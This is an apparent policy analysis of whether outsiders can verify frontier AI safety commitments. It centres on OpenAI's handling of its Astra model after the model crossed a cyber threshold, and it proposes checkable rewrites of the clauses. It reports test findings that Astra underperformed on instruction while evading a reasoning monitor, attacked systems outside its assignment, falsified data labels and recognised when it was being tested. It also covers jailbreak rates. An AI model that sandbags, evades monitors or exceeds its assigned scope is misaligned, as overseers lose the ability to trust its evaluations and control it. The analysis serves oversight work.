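Here pₒ is the share of clauses on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned clauses at random but used each class as often as they actually did. The first coder, who made the table above, put 2 clauses in the public class, 6 under inside access, 3 under expert judgment and 4 under not checkable. With the three changes, the second coder's counts are 2, 5, 4 and 4. They agree on 12 of 15 clauses, so pₒ is 0.80. Chance agreement, pₑ, is (2×2 + 6×5 + 3×4 + 4×4) / 15², or about 0.28, which gives a kappa of about 0.72.

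Researchers often call a kappa above 0.6 substantial agreement, though this is only a convention. Fifteen clauses also give only a very rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.44 to 1. Sixty clauses would roughly halve the uncertainty, so a serious study should code whole frameworks. It should also report which classes the coders confused. If the coders had used only two classes, checkable and not checkable, they would have agreed on 13 clauses instead of 12, but kappa would have fallen to 0.66 because chance agreement is more likely with fewer classes.

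Coders could avoid some disagreements by dividing each if-then commitment into its condition and its action. For Meta's promise, checking whether a model had reached the threshold takes expert judgment, while checking whether work had stopped takes inside access, so coders would rate the two separately. The whole promise would be only as checkable as the part that is harder to check. OpenAI's promises about its "Critical" threshold need to be divided the same way.

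### Verifiable promises can be trivial

A promise's importance does not depend on whether it can be verified. Of Anthropic's four shortfalls in 2024, the late tests were the easiest to establish and probably the least important. The missing techniques were harder to judge, but leaving them out could have made a dangerous model look safe. Similarly, an auditor can far more easily count the 200 employees who receive a risk report than judge whether the report is right.

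Scoring companies by the share of their promises that outsiders can verify would be a mistake. A company with ten promises, four of them verifiable, could add ten more about publication dates and raise its score from 40% to 70% without making anything safer. A better approach is to have a second group of coders rate how much harm could follow from breaking each promise, without seeing how the first group classified it. The promises that most need work are those that are rated high for harm and that nobody can check, such as Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead.

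## What could outsiders check when OpenAI's Astra crossed a threshold?

OpenAI's promise to halt development at its "Critical" threshold is among the commitments that could matter most if broken. For years nobody could test the promise, because no model had come near the threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that a model called Astra might have crossed the threshold for cybersecurity, and it released the model less than four weeks later.

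### What the framework required

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) of "all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems", with no human intervention. The second is that it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets when given only a general goal.

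At that level, OpenAI must have "safeguards that sufficiently minimize associated risks during development", even if it never plans to release the model. It must also "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls "that would meet a Critical standard".

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's own posts.

- July: During a test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face and several other services. Astra had no part in this. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its frontier training for two weeks.
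- 7 August: In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company wrote that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It was pausing any work on the model that fell short of new security controls.
- 18 August: In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed the two-week pause, wrote that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold, and promised to revise the framework.
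- 28 August: It restarted the large run.
- 1 September: In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models at that level, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release.
- 3 September: It released Astra, along with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

### When did the trigger fire?

Version 2 doesn't specify how sure OpenAI has to be before it halts. Taken literally, the halting clause applied as soon as Astra had the ability, even if nobody knew. But OpenAI could act only on what it knew, so in practice the trigger was either the suspicion of 7 August or the finding of 1 September.

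The text supports a good argument for September. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires extra safeguards for models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach" Critical capability. The halting clause does not mention forecasts, which suggests that it covers only models that have reached the threshold.

OpenAI's past practice suggests that Astra crossed the threshold in August, since OpenAI has taken the precaution of treating earlier models, such as GPT-5.3-Codex, as over a threshold. It describes this practice in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. However, describing the practice doesn't commit OpenAI to repeating it, and "cannot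 rule out" could mean a 5% chance or a 90% chance.

The choice of trigger affects how an evaluator would judge the 25 days between the two announcements. If the trigger was the September finding, the halting clause never stopped any work, because OpenAI announced the finding and declared the safeguards sufficient in the same post. If it was the August suspicion, OpenAI has to justify all its work on Astra in between, including restarting the large run four days before the designation. Public evidence shows when OpenAI made each announcement, but the clause's wording doesn't establish which one started the duty to halt.

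Someone with inside access could find out when the evidence first pointed to Critical ability. On 7 August OpenAI cited tests from the previous few days. If an earlier test or an internal forecast had already suggested this, the duty to add safeguards began sooner, when OpenAI was monitoring only the work it considered riskiest.

The best evidence on whether the September finding was right comes from OpenAI's own experts, who supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's protections on a build that turned out to lack some of them, and 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. These results fit the second condition fairly well but give weaker support for the first, which requires "many" systems. However, OpenAI's summary of its finding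 reads like a paraphrase of the first condition.

Irregular, the outside firm that tested Astra's hacking ability, found that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI therefore rated Astra as more dangerous than the outside evidence alone shows, which is the safer way to be wrong. OpenAI has withheld the names of the browser and the operating system because their flaws may still be open to attack. That is a good reason, but it means only experts with inside access can check the finding.

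Findings that a model is below a threshold are harder to trust, because the model may have held back. In one test, OpenAI's staff told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried this covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the result doesn't show that it would hold back on its own. But OpenAI rated it below the High threshold for AI self-improvement, and an evaluator should ask how the company ruled out deliberate underperformance there. In principle, Version 2 allows for this by calling for tests that overcome deliberate underperformance or for a cautious upper limit on the model's assumed ability.

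### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI's own public account is enough to establish that it paused only part of Astra's development. On 7 August it paused the work that did not meet its new controls. On 18 August a "significant number" of workloads were still paused, but some Astra training and testing met the requirements, and smaller-scale training continued.

Whether OpenAI broke the halting clause depends partly on what "development" means, and version 2 doesn't define it. Testing a model to find out how dangerous it is hardly counts, since OpenAI would otherwise have to stop the tests it needs to choose safeguards. Smaller training runs are harder to exempt because, although OpenAI describes them as a way to study the model's behavior and validate safeguards, they can also produce a more capable model. An auditor could check whether any of these runs contributed to the version of Astra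 that OpenAI released.

The word "specified" matters even more, because OpenAI can end the halt by writing the standard, even before meeting it. The 7 August post already refers to "strengthened security control requirements", so OpenAI could argue that the halt ended on the day it began. A critic could point to the 18 August post, which describes OpenAI defining the requirements and starting to implement them over several weeks. That suggests OpenAI was still writing the standard while some Astra training went on. Someone with inside access could settle the question by checking a dated copy of the requirements.

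The question of whether those requirements "would meet a Critical standard" cannot be answered as worded, because Version 2 sets out a High standard for security controls but no Critical one.

The two-week pause is weak evidence that OpenAI obeyed the clause, because OpenAI links the pause to the Hugging Face incident, and the dates support this. If a two-week pause was over by 18 August, it must have begun by about 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. According to Axios, an OpenAI engineer told a security conference that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported the pause alongside the framework's commitment to stop at the Critical threshold. She also wrote that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, although at that point the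 company had written only that Astra might.

The longer hold on the large run is closer to what the clause describes. That run was for future versions of Astra, and OpenAI restarted it only after putting new safety and security requirements in place. The restart was consistent with the clause if the written standard was complete by 28 August. It is debatable whether the clause covers a future version, since OpenAI had not yet tested that version.

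Outsiders also can't tell whether the paused work really stopped. Checking would require comparing the logs of OpenAI's computing clusters with a list of every workload that used Astra.

### Who decided that the safeguards were enough?

Outsiders can tell from public evidence who made the decision. In the system card, OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation informed by an internal Safeguards Report, and that the company's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient for release. This is the procedure in version 2. A committee of the board oversees such decisions, but the card does not describe what the committee did in this case.

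It is much less clear what standard the leadership used to judge the safeguards. Version 2 lists what the advisory group should consider, including the model's abilities, how well the safeguards work, and the risk other companies' models already pose. Well before Astra, AI Lab Watch complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

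In testing, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests that attackers had disguised to get past its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had the remaining 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of getting past Astra at least once. The chance should be much lower for the released product, because the test left out the classifiers that also screen requests, and its prompts came from attacks designed to beat earlier models. Version 2 gives no way to decide whether the combination of trained refusals and classifiers is sufficient.

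An auditor could check one part of the procedure. For each safeguard, OpenAI promises to identify a way of measuring how well it works and "an efficacy threshold", in effect a passing mark. The public summary of the Safeguards Report gives many results but not the passing marks. Someone with the full report could check whether OpenAI set those marks before it saw the results and whether Astra's safeguards reached them, though the marks might still be too low.

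The same gap affects the duty to have safeguards during development. OpenAI has published a fairly detailed description of these safeguards. Its monitoring system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A misbehaving model could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first detected the activity. An auditor could measure how often OpenAI met those time limits, but could not determine whether an hour is short enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a model that can break into hardened systems.

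### What did outside testers examine?

Version 2 calls for outside testing only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. On 7 August OpenAI went further and promised to have government agencies and safety organizations test Astra's capabilities. The system card describes several outside tests besides Irregular's. The table covers those most relevant to hacking and misalignment.

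| Tester | What it examined | What it found | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Whether Astra attacks systems outside its assignment | It did so in 60 of 499 simulated runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly forbade it | Astra often suspected that the setting was simulated |
| AISI | Abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring | It can solve much harder math problems than earlier models without writing out its reasoning | AISI had limited time and did not test whether Astra evades monitors |
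| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | It falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol | Testing lasted three days |
| Four red-teaming firms | Ways around the safeguards on the released model | They found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity | OpenAI does not name the firms |

AISI's first result helps check one of OpenAI's. OpenAI gave Astra very difficult hacking problems and planted a tempting target outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the target in about 55% of runs and Astra in none. In a different but related test by AISI, Astra went outside its assignment in 12% of the runs where the rules didn't cover doing so. A reader who had seen only OpenAI's test could have concluded that Astra no longer went outside its assignments. AISI is still studying whether Astra does this only when it correctly guesses that nothing in the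 test is real, so 12% may overstate the danger.

Apollo Research believes the low rates of misbehavior it found are not substantial evidence either way, because testing time was short and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one high setting and 51% at the highest. This weakens an important part of OpenAI's case for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and can sometimes evade internal monitors when told to, but adds that it is less likely to violate safety restrictions in the first place, a claim that rests mostly on behavior in tests.

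OpenAI seems to have accepted some of this criticism. On 9 September, six days after the release, it expanded the system card's account of its limitations, adding that the lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere. OpenAI dated and described the change, so outsiders can easily check it. But anyone who decided on the first day whether to use Astra had a less cautious version of the card.

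All these tests covered the model or the safeguards around its release. The system card describes no outside check on whether OpenAI halted work in August as it was supposed to, or whether its training environment was secure. OpenAI's embedded assessors, who might have checked such things, did not arrive until November. The card also reports no government test of Astra's hacking ability, although AISI evidently planned one.

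### Revising the rules after the first test

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. The update was still pending on 18 August, and on 1 September OpenAI designated Astra using the conditions from version 2. This was not a breach, because OpenAI had stated only an expectation. But it meant that OpenAI had to work out what Critical safeguards should be when it already had a model that needed them.

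OpenAI's reason for the revision is plausible. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the document dates from 2023, when these thresholds were hypothetical. OpenAI wants a broader framework that covers monitoring, alignment and security throughout training. The timing still carries a risk, because a company that has just had to apply a clause for the first time knows how hard it is to obey as well as what it lacks.

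Like Anthropic, OpenAI has a separate document for California's Senate Bill 53, so breaking the halting clause may not break the law. That document, the Frontier Governance Framework, repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word as its top tier for cyber offense, but its section on mitigations contains no instruction to halt development. In that section, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. A model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development", which implies but does not state that other models may not be approved.

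### Did the framework change what OpenAI did?

On the more favorable reading, the framework worked. OpenAI found a dangerous ability, disclosed it the next day, told the White House though it didn't have to, and held back its most capable model. Axios said this could be the first time a frontier company committed to slowing its own model because of cyber risks. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, and OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" from its security work. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Altman says the company had "always said" it would slow down if capabilities outpaced safety.

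On the less favorable reading, OpenAI was judging itself. It wrote the threshold, ran the decisive tests, set the conditions for resuming work, and ruled that it had met them. It also had a commercial reason to rule that way. Fortune (2026) reports that the company sees sales of AI for cyber defense as a critical revenue stream. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that by 10 August, three days after OpenAI's first announcement, the company was already saying that it would eventually release Astra. An open-minded review of the safeguards should have left open the possibility of not releasing it.

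Both readings can be true, since a company can make real sacrifices and still be a poor judge of whether it has done enough. It is harder to separate the effects of the framework from those of the Hugging Face incident, which would have alarmed OpenAI even without a framework. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause and much of the security work to the incident, and other measures to the August finding about Astra. One of those other measures was to monitor all use of Astra with tools, which its rules had previously required only for training and evaluations. This change is less dramatic than a pause, but it is probably the best public evidence that the framework itself made a difference.

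Internal records could show more, especially the planned release date. OpenAI had not announced one before August, so outsiders can't calculate how long it delayed the model. If its July plans scheduled the release for early September, the delay was close to zero.

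## How could the unverifiable commitments be rewritten?

OpenAI's halting clause did not specify how sure the company had to be before it stopped, which work counted as development, or what standard it had to meet before resuming. OpenAI could have settled all three in advance in about a hundred words. Companies could fix many other commitments in the same way, though some fixes would be a heavy burden, and a few commitments cannot be fixed.

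The rewritten clauses below are illustrations. No company has proposed or endorsed them, and the numbers in them are invented.

### A template for a checkable commitment

| The clause should state | Weak wording | Checkable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | "We" | The head of security |
| On what trigger | When the model is dangerous | When a test score reaches 60%, or when the safety team can't rule the ability out |
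| Doing what | Applying appropriate safeguards | Stopping all training of that model |
| By when | As soon as practical | Within 24 hours |
| Leaving what record | Nothing | A signed and dated memo, kept for five years |
| Checked by whom | Nobody | An outside reviewer who can ask for the memo and the logs |
| With what consequence | None | No release until the reviewer confirms that the company has fixed the problem |
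| How the clause may change | At any time | With 90 days' notice and a published reason, and never while the trigger applies |

A company could specify the record, the checker, the consequence and the rule for changes once and apply them to all its commitments, so that each clause of its framework wouldn't have to repeat all eight parts.

The trigger needs the most care, since the company usually decides whether it applies. One solution is to require a named person to record, by a fixed date, that the model has crossed, has not crossed, or may have crossed the threshold. "May have crossed" would count as crossing.

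Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) give similar advice about optional clauses in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. Under a 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, for example, the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on capabilities and safeguards. They suggest that Anthropic specify when it will consult experts, such as whenever a test result comes within 20% of the threshold or an employee objects in writing. Google DeepMind, similarly, states that it expects its security measures to "evolve substantially". Homewood and colleagues suggest that it name the sources it will learn from, how it will choose new measures, and who must put them in place.

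### Four clauses, rewritten

**A promise to stop.** OpenAI promises to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A checkable version might read:

> If the Safety Advisory Group cannot rule out in writing that a model has a Critical ability, the head of research stops all training of that model and its successors within 24 hours. Tests may continue if the group approves each one. Training resumes only when OpenAI has written a Critical standard and an outside assessor has confirmed that OpenAI meets it. The assessor may see the computing logs. If training continues in breach of this clause, OpenAI tells the public within 72 hours and does not release the model until the board has reviewed the breach. OpenAI may not change this clause during a halt.

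This wording would have required the halt on Astra to begin by 8 August, so the Astra training that continued that month would have been a breach. An assessor with the logs and the written standard could also have determined whether OpenAI restarted its large training run too early.

OpenAI would give up some useful work, since it describes its smaller runs as a way to validate safeguards. It would also have to accept false alarms. If only one in five models has the ability when the group can't rule it out, four in five halts will be unnecessary. These false alarms would tempt the group to rule out the ability too readily, so the assessor should also see the memos for models that the group cleared.

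**A promise that depends on competitors.** Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model that lacks a strong argument for safety if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close. The delay lasts until Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. The rewrite replaces the belief with a regular written finding:

> Once Anthropic has crossed its automated research threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer records every three months whether Anthropic is at least three months ahead of all its competitors. The record includes the evidence and goes to the board and an outside reviewer. If Anthropic is that far ahead, it does not release a more capable model or start a larger training run until the reviewer accepts its safety argument or a later record shows that it is no longer that far ahead. If the officer cannot tell, the same restrictions apply for 90 days.

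The reviewer could check whether the finding follows from the recorded evidence without needing competitors' secrets. Anthropic also could no longer avoid the delay by not assessing its lead.

Anthropic would probably refuse to make this promise, though, because a 90-day delay would use up half of a six-month lead, and if a competitor had already caught up, Anthropic would fall 90 days behind. The quarterly record would still be useful without the 90-day rule, because an evaluator could later compare what the company believed about its lead with what it did.

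**A promise to make an effort.** Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match a competitor's much better safeguard if it could do so at a similar cost or less. Nobody can say how much effort is significant, but a reviewer can check whether somebody made a decision:

> When an employee or an outside reviewer reports such a safeguard in writing, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides within 30 days whether Anthropic will match it. If so, the officer sets a date. If not, Anthropic explains why in the next risk report.

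Anthropic already uses this form elsewhere. One goal on its Roadmap was to finish an internal report by 1 April 2026 on how long it should keep customers' data, and then either publish a new goal or announce that it wasn't setting one. Anthropic finished the report on 29 March. On 5 May, six days before the deadline for that decision, it announced that it would not set a new goal because other internal processes would push the work along. Anthropic kept this promise exactly. Outsiders got a decision, a date and a reason they could dispute, but Anthropic was free to decide against a new goal.

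**A promise about motive.** Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" lowering a Roadmap goal simply because it can't achieve it. Since outsiders can't see motives, the rewrite relies on dates:

> Anthropic may change a goal or its target date until 60 days before that date, if it publishes the reason. After that, it grades the goal as met, partly met or missed before changing or retiring it.

Anyone could apply this rule using the public archive of old goals. Anthropic changed the deadline for its extreme-security prototype ten days before the goal was due, so it would have had to grade that goal before moving the deadline. It would also have had to grade the goal about Claude's Constitution before retiring it.

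The rule can't distinguish good reasons for missing a goal from bad ones. Anthropic may well have been right to put other security work ahead of the prototype, but a grade of "missed" would still look like a failure. A company that expects headlines about missed goals may set easier ones. Publishing the reason next to the grade would help a little.

### A clause to label as an aspiration

Anthropic also writes that it will "broadly expect to lead the industry in practices that reduce the risks" once its models can automate research. No observation could show a breach of this commitment, because a company that fell behind could truthfully say it had expected to lead, and there is no agreed way to rank the practices.

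It would be better for Anthropic to keep the sentence and label it an aspiration than to make it checkable by promising to come first in a published ranking, such as SaferAI's. SaferAI's scores measure what companies have written, so the new promise would be about Anthropic's documents rather than its safety.

Labeling a statement as an aspiration would have almost no downside. Staff could still cite it when they argue for a safeguard, and outsiders would know not to count it as a commitment. Companies should probably put all their aspirations in a separate section, since frameworks often mix them with commitments on the same page.

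### Pairing a measured risk with a measured safeguard

Amazon's promise to "apply appropriate safeguards" is harder to repair, because someone has to decide how much protection is enough. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose a method that they adapted from older industries. The company starts with a risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept, and then sets two kinds of measurable threshold:

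- A key risk indicator stands in for the danger. It is usually a score on a test of some harmful ability.
- A key control indicator stands in for the strength of the safeguards, such as the share of attacks they stop.

If the model reaches a given risk score, the safeguards must reach the matching control score. If they can't, the company pauses development until they do. Any two of the three quantities (tolerance, risk threshold and control threshold) determine the third.

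In aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration's risk tolerance is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one per 114,000 years of continuous flight. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set such limits for AI too. Until regulators do, companies set them implicitly through the safeguards they choose, and outsiders can't tell what the limits are.

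Here is an invented example. A company will accept at most a 1% chance per year that its model helps someone carry out a serious attack. Its experts estimate that 20 groups a year will try. They also estimate how likely a group is to succeed with the model's full help, which depends on the model's score on a test. The share of groups that may get past the safeguards is then:

allowed share = tolerance / (number of groups × chance of success)

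At a score of 60%, the chance of success is 5%, so the allowed share is 0.01 / (20 × 0.05), or 1%. The safeguards must stop the other 99%.

| Test score (risk indicator) | Chance that a group succeeds with full help | Share of groups the safeguards must stop (control indicator) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 95% |
| 60% | 5% | 99% |
| 80% | 20% | 99.75% |

Suppose the company's safeguards stop 98% of groups. It could release the model that scored 40% but not the one that scored 60%, because the second model's yearly risk would be about 2%, twice the tolerance. Campos and colleagues note that companies have few safeguards against the worst risks, so in practice they can mainly vary how capable a model they build.

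Amazon's clause could then read:

> If a model scores 60% or more on the test, the head of the development team does not release it until outside testers have confirmed that its safeguards stop at least 99% of capable groups.

This wording gives critics and the company something definite to argue about, but its numbers are only as reliable as the estimates behind them. If 60 groups try instead of 20, the yearly risk is about 3%, and the company will have exceeded its risk tolerance despite keeping its promise. Campos and colleagues also give a fictional example, in which a score of 60% on a hacking benchmark requires a particular level of security, and they admit that such links are still hard to establish. One method they suggest is to ask a panel of experts which tasks a model would have to complete before it made a criminal group noticeably more likely to succeed, and to build the test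 from those tasks.

The control indicator is also hard to measure when the required success rate is high. To be 95% confident that the safeguards stop at least 99% of groups, testers would have to simulate about 300 capable groups, and all of them would have to fail. For 99.75%, they would need almost 1,200. No company is likely to run a test that large. Campos and colleagues likewise think that beyond some level of danger, testing will not be enough and companies will need other evidence that a model is safe. As of early 2025, they knew of no method that could provide strong assurance of that kind.

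Two additions would make the pairs more useful. Stelling and colleagues recommend a safety margin because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, so the company might apply the 60% row to any model that scores 50%. Campos and colleagues want companies to set the thresholds before the final training run, when nobody knows the score and there is less commercial pressure to set them where the model will pass.

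Even rough pairs seem better than the word "appropriate", because an outsider who thinks 20 groups is too low can say so, and the company then has to defend the figure or change it.

### Third-party compliance reviews

A clause that names an outside reviewer is useful only if someone is available to do the review. Homewood and colleagues describe how an independent firm could review whether a company follows its own framework. They don't cover whether the framework is adequate, which they treat as a separate kind of review.

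Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer, including law firms, consultants and security auditors. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) know how to run a compliance review and keep secrets but know little about frontier AI. Evaluators such as METR have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Homewood and colleagues therefore favor combining the two, though sharing responsibility can make it unclear who is accountable for a mistake.

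The reviewer could use four kinds of evidence, which can be illustrated with OpenAI's halting clause:

- Structural evidence, such as organization charts and board minutes, would show who had the authority to order a halt.
- Procedural evidence, such as internal reports and approval emails, would show whether somebody ordered it and when.
- Operational evidence, such as staff interviews and messages, would show whether people obeyed the order or worked around it.
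- Technical evidence, such as system logs, would show whether the training stopped.

Next, the reviewer needs a way to rate compliance. The easiest is to grade each commitment as written, but vague commitments leave the grade open to interpretation. The reviewer could instead list controls, which are specific measures that should exist if the company is keeping its promise, and mark each one yes or no. In one of the paper's examples, the objective is to keep a model's safety case accurate after release, and the controls include two designated monitors and a quarterly review of possible threats. A more elaborate method rates how mature each process is on a five-level scale, usually with the third level as the target.

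Controls are easier to check than promises, but the company, or a firm it hires, writes them. The company could appoint both monitors and hold every quarterly review even though its safety case was wrong. The reviewer should therefore first ask whether carrying out all the controls would fulfill the promise.

Homewood and colleagues combine the options into three packages:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
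|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an AI evaluator | Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
| Rating | Framework as written | Short list of controls | Detailed list of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
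| If the company has fallen short | No delay | Delays some actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delays some actions until it complies in more key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist package would add very little. Its reviewer would see the charts and minutes but not the logs, and the public would learn only that a review had happened. That might reassure people without justification. Homewood and colleagues think a company could reasonably begin there, and one that does may go further later. But an assessor should not count such a review as evidence of compliance.

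Annual reviews are also too slow for some promises. OpenAI went from suspecting that Astra was Critical to releasing it in less than four weeks, so a yearly review could have come many months after the release. An event such as a planned release could instead trigger a review, but companies are likely to resist such reviews because they could delay a launch. A reasonable compromise would be to review routine promises annually and to hold an immediate review whenever a threshold clause applies.

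The company pays fees for a review, and its staff spend time on interviews and documents. A reviewer who wants to keep a client may be too generous. Employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation or own shares that a bad result would hurt. Lawyers may worry that a written finding could become evidence of negligence in court. Homewood and colleagues suggest private interviews, whistleblower protection and a reviewer who sells the company nothing else. These measures would help, but reviewers will still fear losing the client as long as the company chooses and pays them.

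Leaks are the most serious risk, because a reviewer may learn how a company protects its models. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That is only about 12 a year in total, and most of the third parties were presumably not reviewers. But one stolen frontier model could do far more damage than an ordinary leak. A company can reduce the risk by tracking which files the reviewer opens and letting them read the most sensitive ones only on site.

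Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers list every commitment that needs more definition. The company would then know which clauses reviewers had tried and failed to check, and could rewrite them. This is the proposal's most useful idea for evaluability and one of the easiest to carry out.

### Who graded Anthropic's red-teaming goal?

One goal on Anthropic's Roadmap shows how verifiable a company can make a commitment without an outside checker. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers. By 1 January 2027, the method had to match or exceed the "current collective abilities" of everyone in its bug bounty program. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the wording of the goal and its test, a report on whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those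 from the bounties.

This clause is good by the template's standard because it has an action, a deadline, a comparison and a record. Anthropic published it well before the last of the bounties in the comparison ended, so the company could not have fitted the goal to the result. Anthropic also had only "moderate confidence" of success, which suggests that the goal was not trivial.

Anthropic reported the goal complete on 6 October. The machine won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other, which is unlikely to be luck. The comparisons overlap because they reuse the same eight questions, but even if each question counts only once, the machine would have just a 1 in 256 chance of winning all eight if the two methods were equally good.

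However, Anthropic itself set the goal, built the system, ran the comparison, and judged the result, concluding that its own findings were more substantial. GovAI had warned after the February rewrite that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". An outside grader might have questioned two parts of the result.

The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison Anthropic reported used only its biological classifiers. The result therefore doesn't show whether the method works as well for chemical weapons.

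Anthropic also compared its system with the best single submission on each question, although the goal was about what all the participants could do together. Suppose that on one question the participants found 40 different jailbreaks, the best of which scored 80 points, and the automated system found one that scored 85. The system would win the comparison even though the participants had found far more jailbreaks. Whether its findings were "more substantial in aggregate" depends on how Anthropic weighs the number of jailbreaks against their quality, which it didn't specify in February. It has promised a more detailed post, which may settle the question.

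An outside check would be fairly simple. Anthropic could give the human and machine jailbreaks to an evaluator to score, without saying which were which. The evaluator would publish only the totals, so attackers wouldn't learn the jailbreaks. Anthropic probably met its goal, or at least the biological half of it, and a blind rescoring would let it show that to people who don't trust its judgment.

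One less precise goal on the Roadmap will be harder to grade. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027, and in October it added goals in two more areas to that list. This was sensible because it is building more data centers of its own, but adding items changes the percentage completed. A company that had finished 12 of 20 items could add 10 easy ones, finish them all, and go from 60% to 73%. Anthropic should grade the original list and the additions separately.

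### Do precise rules distort the work?

Some people who have worked under precise commitments think such commitments do more harm than good. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy in February 2026, now thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he once believed. If a company predicts the future badly, its rules force it to do the wrong thing. Karnofsky worries, for example, that the old policy's emphasis on protecting model weights drew attention away from many small, dull security fixes. When a rule is burdensome and seems to achieve little, staff may also follow its letter and ignore its purpose.

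Anthropic's history gives this view some support. An early version of its policy required testers to spend a set amount of computing power, 1% in the example Anthropic gives, on drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic dropped this requirement in October 2024, explaining that specific methods can become outdated as research advances.

But Karnofsky also credits the policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak for certain dangerous uses, because the whole company knew what it was trying to achieve. He expects the Roadmap to work partly because its goals are more specific than the old ones. So he objects less to precision than to rigidity and to what a company has to do when it falls short.

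A company could deal with outdated rules by keeping the procedure constant and letting the standard change. The framework would state who tests the model, when, what record they keep and who checks it. A separate annex would contain the details most likely to go out of date, such as the 1% figure or the test scores that trigger a safeguard, which the company could revise without changing the commitment.

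The company could weaken the annex when it becomes inconvenient, for example by raising a threshold from 60% to 70% a week before releasing a model that scores 65%. Having to publish a reason for every change wouldn't prevent this, because a company can nearly always find a respectable one. A better protection is to report results under both the old and new standards for one cycle. Readers would then see that the model had crossed the old threshold and could decide whether the reason for the change was good enough.

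This does not remove the incentive to avoid declaring a threshold crossed when that would mean an expensive halt. Karnofsky felt this pressure under the old policy, though he doesn't think it led Anthropic to any unreasonable decisions. One remedy is to make the consequences gradual, so that a company has less to lose from an honest finding. The first threshold might require only a public notice and an outside review, and the next might require a delay. Another remedy is to have someone outside the company decide whether a threshold has been crossed.

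Looser promises distort judgment too. Under the current policy, Anthropic mostly has to produce good arguments. Mowshowitz objects that a company can always convince itself with a safety case if it wants to badly enough, and he takes the lack of clear red lines as a bad sign. He seems right that removing the rule only shifts the pressure from deciding whether the model crossed the threshold to deciding whether the argument is strong.

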